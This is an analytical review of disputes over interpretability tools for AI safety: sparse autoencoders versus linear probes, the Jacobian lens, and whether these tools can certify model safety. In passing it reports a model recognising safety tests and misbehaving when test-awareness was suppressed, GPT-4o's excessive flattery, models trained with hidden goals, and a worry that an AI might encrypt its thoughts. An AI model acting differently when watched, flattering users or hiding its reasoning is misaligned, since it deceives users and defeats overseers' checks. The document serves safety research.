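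Late in 2025 the DeepMind team published a broader change of plan, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It recommends choosing a safety problem that current models show, trying the simplest method first, and measuring success on a concrete task. Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), defended the older aim of understanding networks completely. Gao, who works at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion, argues that someone who does not know why a safety method works cannot tell when it will stop working.

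### Whether the tools find real structure

Interpretability researchers have mistaken illusions for discoveries before. Hendrycks and Hiscott give the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led a model to its answer. In 2020 researchers set layers of a model to random values and found that some of these maps barely changed. A convincing map of this kind was therefore about as likely to come from such a model as from a trained one, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1.

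SAEs may have a similar weakness. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested them on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although their reconstructions explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. So an SAE can rebuild activations fairly well from mostly wrong features. Real models may differ from artificial data, but nobody has a list of their true features to check against.

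Researchers get stronger evidence by changing something inside a model and predicting what will happen. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), did this with a new tool, the Jacobian lens. For each layer they calculated

J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

The fraction measures how much a tiny change at that layer alters the last layer, at the same word and at later ones. J is the average of this fraction over a thousand prompts, so it reflects what an activation generally leads the model to output, not its effect in one context. Multiplying a layer's activations by J and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to output, now or later.

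The lists often contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues call the corresponding part of the activations the J-space. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in any layer, but it affects how the model reasons. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space of a model reading a Spanish passage, the model answered that the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the language's word for hello, but it kept writing in Spanish. Anthropic, where the team works, reports that Claude still conversed normally without its J-space but lost its more complex reasoning.

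Anthropic invited outsiders to comment on the paper, including Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), he considers another explanation for some of the results. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne should first represent France and then Paris. If replacing "France" changes the answer, this might only be because the activations for France and Paris are similar. In that case, replacing "Paris" in the middle layers should work about as well. Gurnee and colleagues found that replacing the country worked significantly better.

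Nanda repeated the core experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from a different developer. On some prompts the two replacements worked about equally well, so the pattern was less clear than in the original. He was still persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the lens gives partial access to it. He was not convinced of every detail, and he took no strong view on whether this memory resembles the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists associate with consciousness.

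Both teams judge evidence by whether an intervention has the predicted effect and whether others can reproduce it. By that standard, there is strong evidence that the lens finds something real, but much weaker evidence that a model contains a definite list of human concepts for tools to recover. Smith and colleagues think current SAEs are far from finding such a list, and doubt whether one exists.

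### Whether the tools beat simpler methods

Smith and colleagues tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests. They used a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 model, trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 of a different kind. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, wording meant to trick a model into complying. Others were made harmless by changing what the user wanted, such as only having the text put in capital letters. The final test used jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

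The team expected SAEs to do well on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector built from a few meaningful features should have less chance to learn accidental patterns than a probe that uses every activation. The opposite happened:

- The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one.
- A detector using one SAE feature could not even fit the training examples.
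- A detector using about 20 features handled familiar prompts but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.
- Further training of the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

The SAEs also seem to discard relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on the original SAE's reconstructions of the activations, the probe's score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

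SAEs did help the team find a flaw in an early version of the data. All the questions in it were harmless, so a detector could have succeeded by looking for question marks. The team removed such clues before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used simpler tools to find similar flaws in data. They also compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on many datasets. SAE probes sometimes won, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement.

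Kantamneni and colleagues recall in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that early successes kept disappearing when they tried harder to find a good rival method, which was discouraging "because we really wanted SAEs to win". Their negative result is more convincing because they had hoped for the opposite. Suppose a hopeful team has a 60 per cent chance of reporting that SAEs are worse if they are, and a 5 per cent chance if they are not, while for a hostile team the chances are 90 and 30 per cent. The hopeful team's negative report is then 12 times as likely if SAEs are worse than if they are not, and the hostile team's is only 3 times as likely.

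The reports are not fully independent, since Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. But Smith and colleagues also cite other groups' failures in using SAEs to remove knowledge from models and to steer them, as well as an Apollo Research experiment in which linear probes beat SAEs at detecting deception. An Anthropic team did find that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting biological misuse when it pooled information from the whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs pooled this way can beat a simple probe on a single word, but don't consistently beat a better-designed probe that also uses the whole text.

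Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model had stopped misbehaving on the company's existing safety tests, partly because it had learned to recognise them. When its researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, sparse autoencoders did not perform better. Nanda (2025) used the case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, to argue for testing methods on concrete safety problems.

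Both sides would accept a fair comparison on a defined task as a test. SAEs have mostly failed such tests when the task is to detect or steer a property that researchers can already name. They may still be the better tool for discovering what nobody thought to look for. The DeepMind team thinks they are, and credits them with helping to uncover hidden goals that researchers had trained into a model. Discovery is harder to score because the result also depends on the user's skill.

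### Whether the tools can certify that a model is safe

Finding a fault in a model is much easier than showing that it has none. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden dangerous aim, and a tool flags 60 per cent of those models and 5 per cent of the safe ones. If the tool flagged a model, the probability that it had a hidden dangerous aim would rise from 10 to 57 per cent, which would justify a thorough investigation. If the tool didn't flag it, the probability would fall only to 4.5 per cent. To lower it to 0.1 per cent with the same rate of false alarms, the tool would have to flag more than 99 per cent of the dangerous models.

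The people in this dispute agree that no current tool does anything like that. Nanda expects the Jacobian lens to be moderately useful for suggesting hypotheses in safety audits, but also expects many false alarms and does not expect it to flag everything important. Gurnee and colleagues call it imperfect and incomplete. Even Gao reports that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding so far devised.

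In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) defends the field but concedes that he has no safety success story to cite. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, OpenAI fixed the problem without studying the model's internal mechanisms. Amodei had described a more encouraging exercise, in which one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools. The exercise shows that the tools can help, but not that they would find a fault nobody had planted.

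People disagree about whether the tools will ever be good enough. Potts points out that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed systems that people built. Gao illustrates progress by comparing two circuits, the parts of a model that produce a particular behaviour. One, published in 2022, contained more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team did this by training new models to be easy to interpret, and has not yet shown that the method works on existing ones.

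Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about terabytes is an argument against a short explanation of everything a model does, but a safety audit may only need to answer one question, such as whether the model is lying. A reader of Gao's post replied that even this is too much to ask if the answer has to be certain, because the auditor must rule out any hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would change it. This is a strong objection to certification, but it doesn't apply to an audit that only aims to catch more problems than behavioural tests would alone. Another reader worried that a capable system might encrypt its thoughts, in which case a scan that found no problems would be very weak evidence of safety.

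Amodei's target date of 2027 has not passed. His wording also leaves room for argument about whether Anthropic has met the target, since "most model problems" could mean 51 per cent or 99 per cent of them, and there is no agreed list of problems. Because the community has neither a shared standard nor a completed assessment, the theorem does not apply.

### Whether the work deserves funding

Hendrycks and Hiscott want fewer resources for mechanistic interpretability and advise planning on the assumption that it will fail. They think too much of its support comes from the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and certain funders. The DeepMind team thinks the field has over-invested in SAEs, but it calls complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and does not want that work to stop. Its advice is about where the next researcher would do the most good. If a hundred people were working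 towards complete understanding and ten on practical problems, someone could direct every newcomer to the practical problems and still want the hundred to continue.

Both the reader who called complete understanding unattainable and Kantamneni and colleagues are hedging in the way Kitcher recommends. The reader also wanted most of the ambitious projects in the overall portfolio, and thought it quite plausible that he and Gao hardly disagreed about what to do. Kantamneni and colleagues think it reasonable to keep working on SAEs if one has a promising direction, and in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they distinguish this from believing that current SAEs are great.

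Some of the remaining disagreement is about time. The DeepMind team wants results within about ten years and gives extra weight to the next two to five, in case very powerful AI arrives soon. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have explained beforehand how their theories would change the world. The objection has some merit, but a funder can't use it to choose between projects, because people with hopeless ideas could make it too. Potts would rely mainly on adversarial testing of a model's behaviour for now, and invest seriously in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

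### Where results brought people together

| Claim | Do people still disagree? | Do they share a standard? | Is the evidence conclusive by it? | What is the division about? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tools find real structure | Little about its existence, more about the details | Largely | Yes for the basic J-space result, no for a complete list of features | Acceptance |
| SAEs beat simple methods on a known property | Little | Yes | Nearly; SAEs have mostly lost | Acceptance |
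| The tools can certify safety | Not about current tools, but about future ones | No | No | A forecast |
| The work deserves its funding | Yes | No | Results alone cannot settle it | Pursuit |

Results changed minds where people had agreed on what would count as success. The DeepMind team had invested heavily in SAEs and cut back after SAEs lost to other methods. In the summer of 2025 Nanda told Wiblin on a podcast that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. A year later he accepted the central scientific claim of a paper from Anthropic, the company most closely associated with that vision. The two judgements are compatible, because the lens shows some of what a model is thinking about but little of how it computes the answer.

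This agreement deserves limited weight because a handful of prominent people wrote most of these texts. Nanda contributed to both 2025 reports on SAEs, the pragmatic programme, the interview and the 2026 commentary, so treating them as separate endorsements would count his judgement several times. His replication deserves more weight than his endorsement because another team can check it on a third model.

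In May 2025, a reader who knew only that Amodei called interpretability urgent and that Hendrycks and Hiscott called it misguided might have inferred that the evidence about its tools was inconclusive. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the tools could one day certify safety, but the results on using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to detect harmful requests were already fairly clear, and Hendrycks and Hiscott were citing DeepMind's own experiment.

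The reader could also have mistaken a loss of confidence in one tool for the failure of a whole field. The newsletter version of Hendrycks and Hiscott's article says that DeepMind was giving less priority to mechanistic interpretability, while the version on the AI Frontiers website says this only of SAEs. The website version is correct, because the DeepMind team was moving on to other interpretability work, such as studying models that researchers had trained to deceive. Fourteen months later, Gurnee and colleagues published their results with a different tool.
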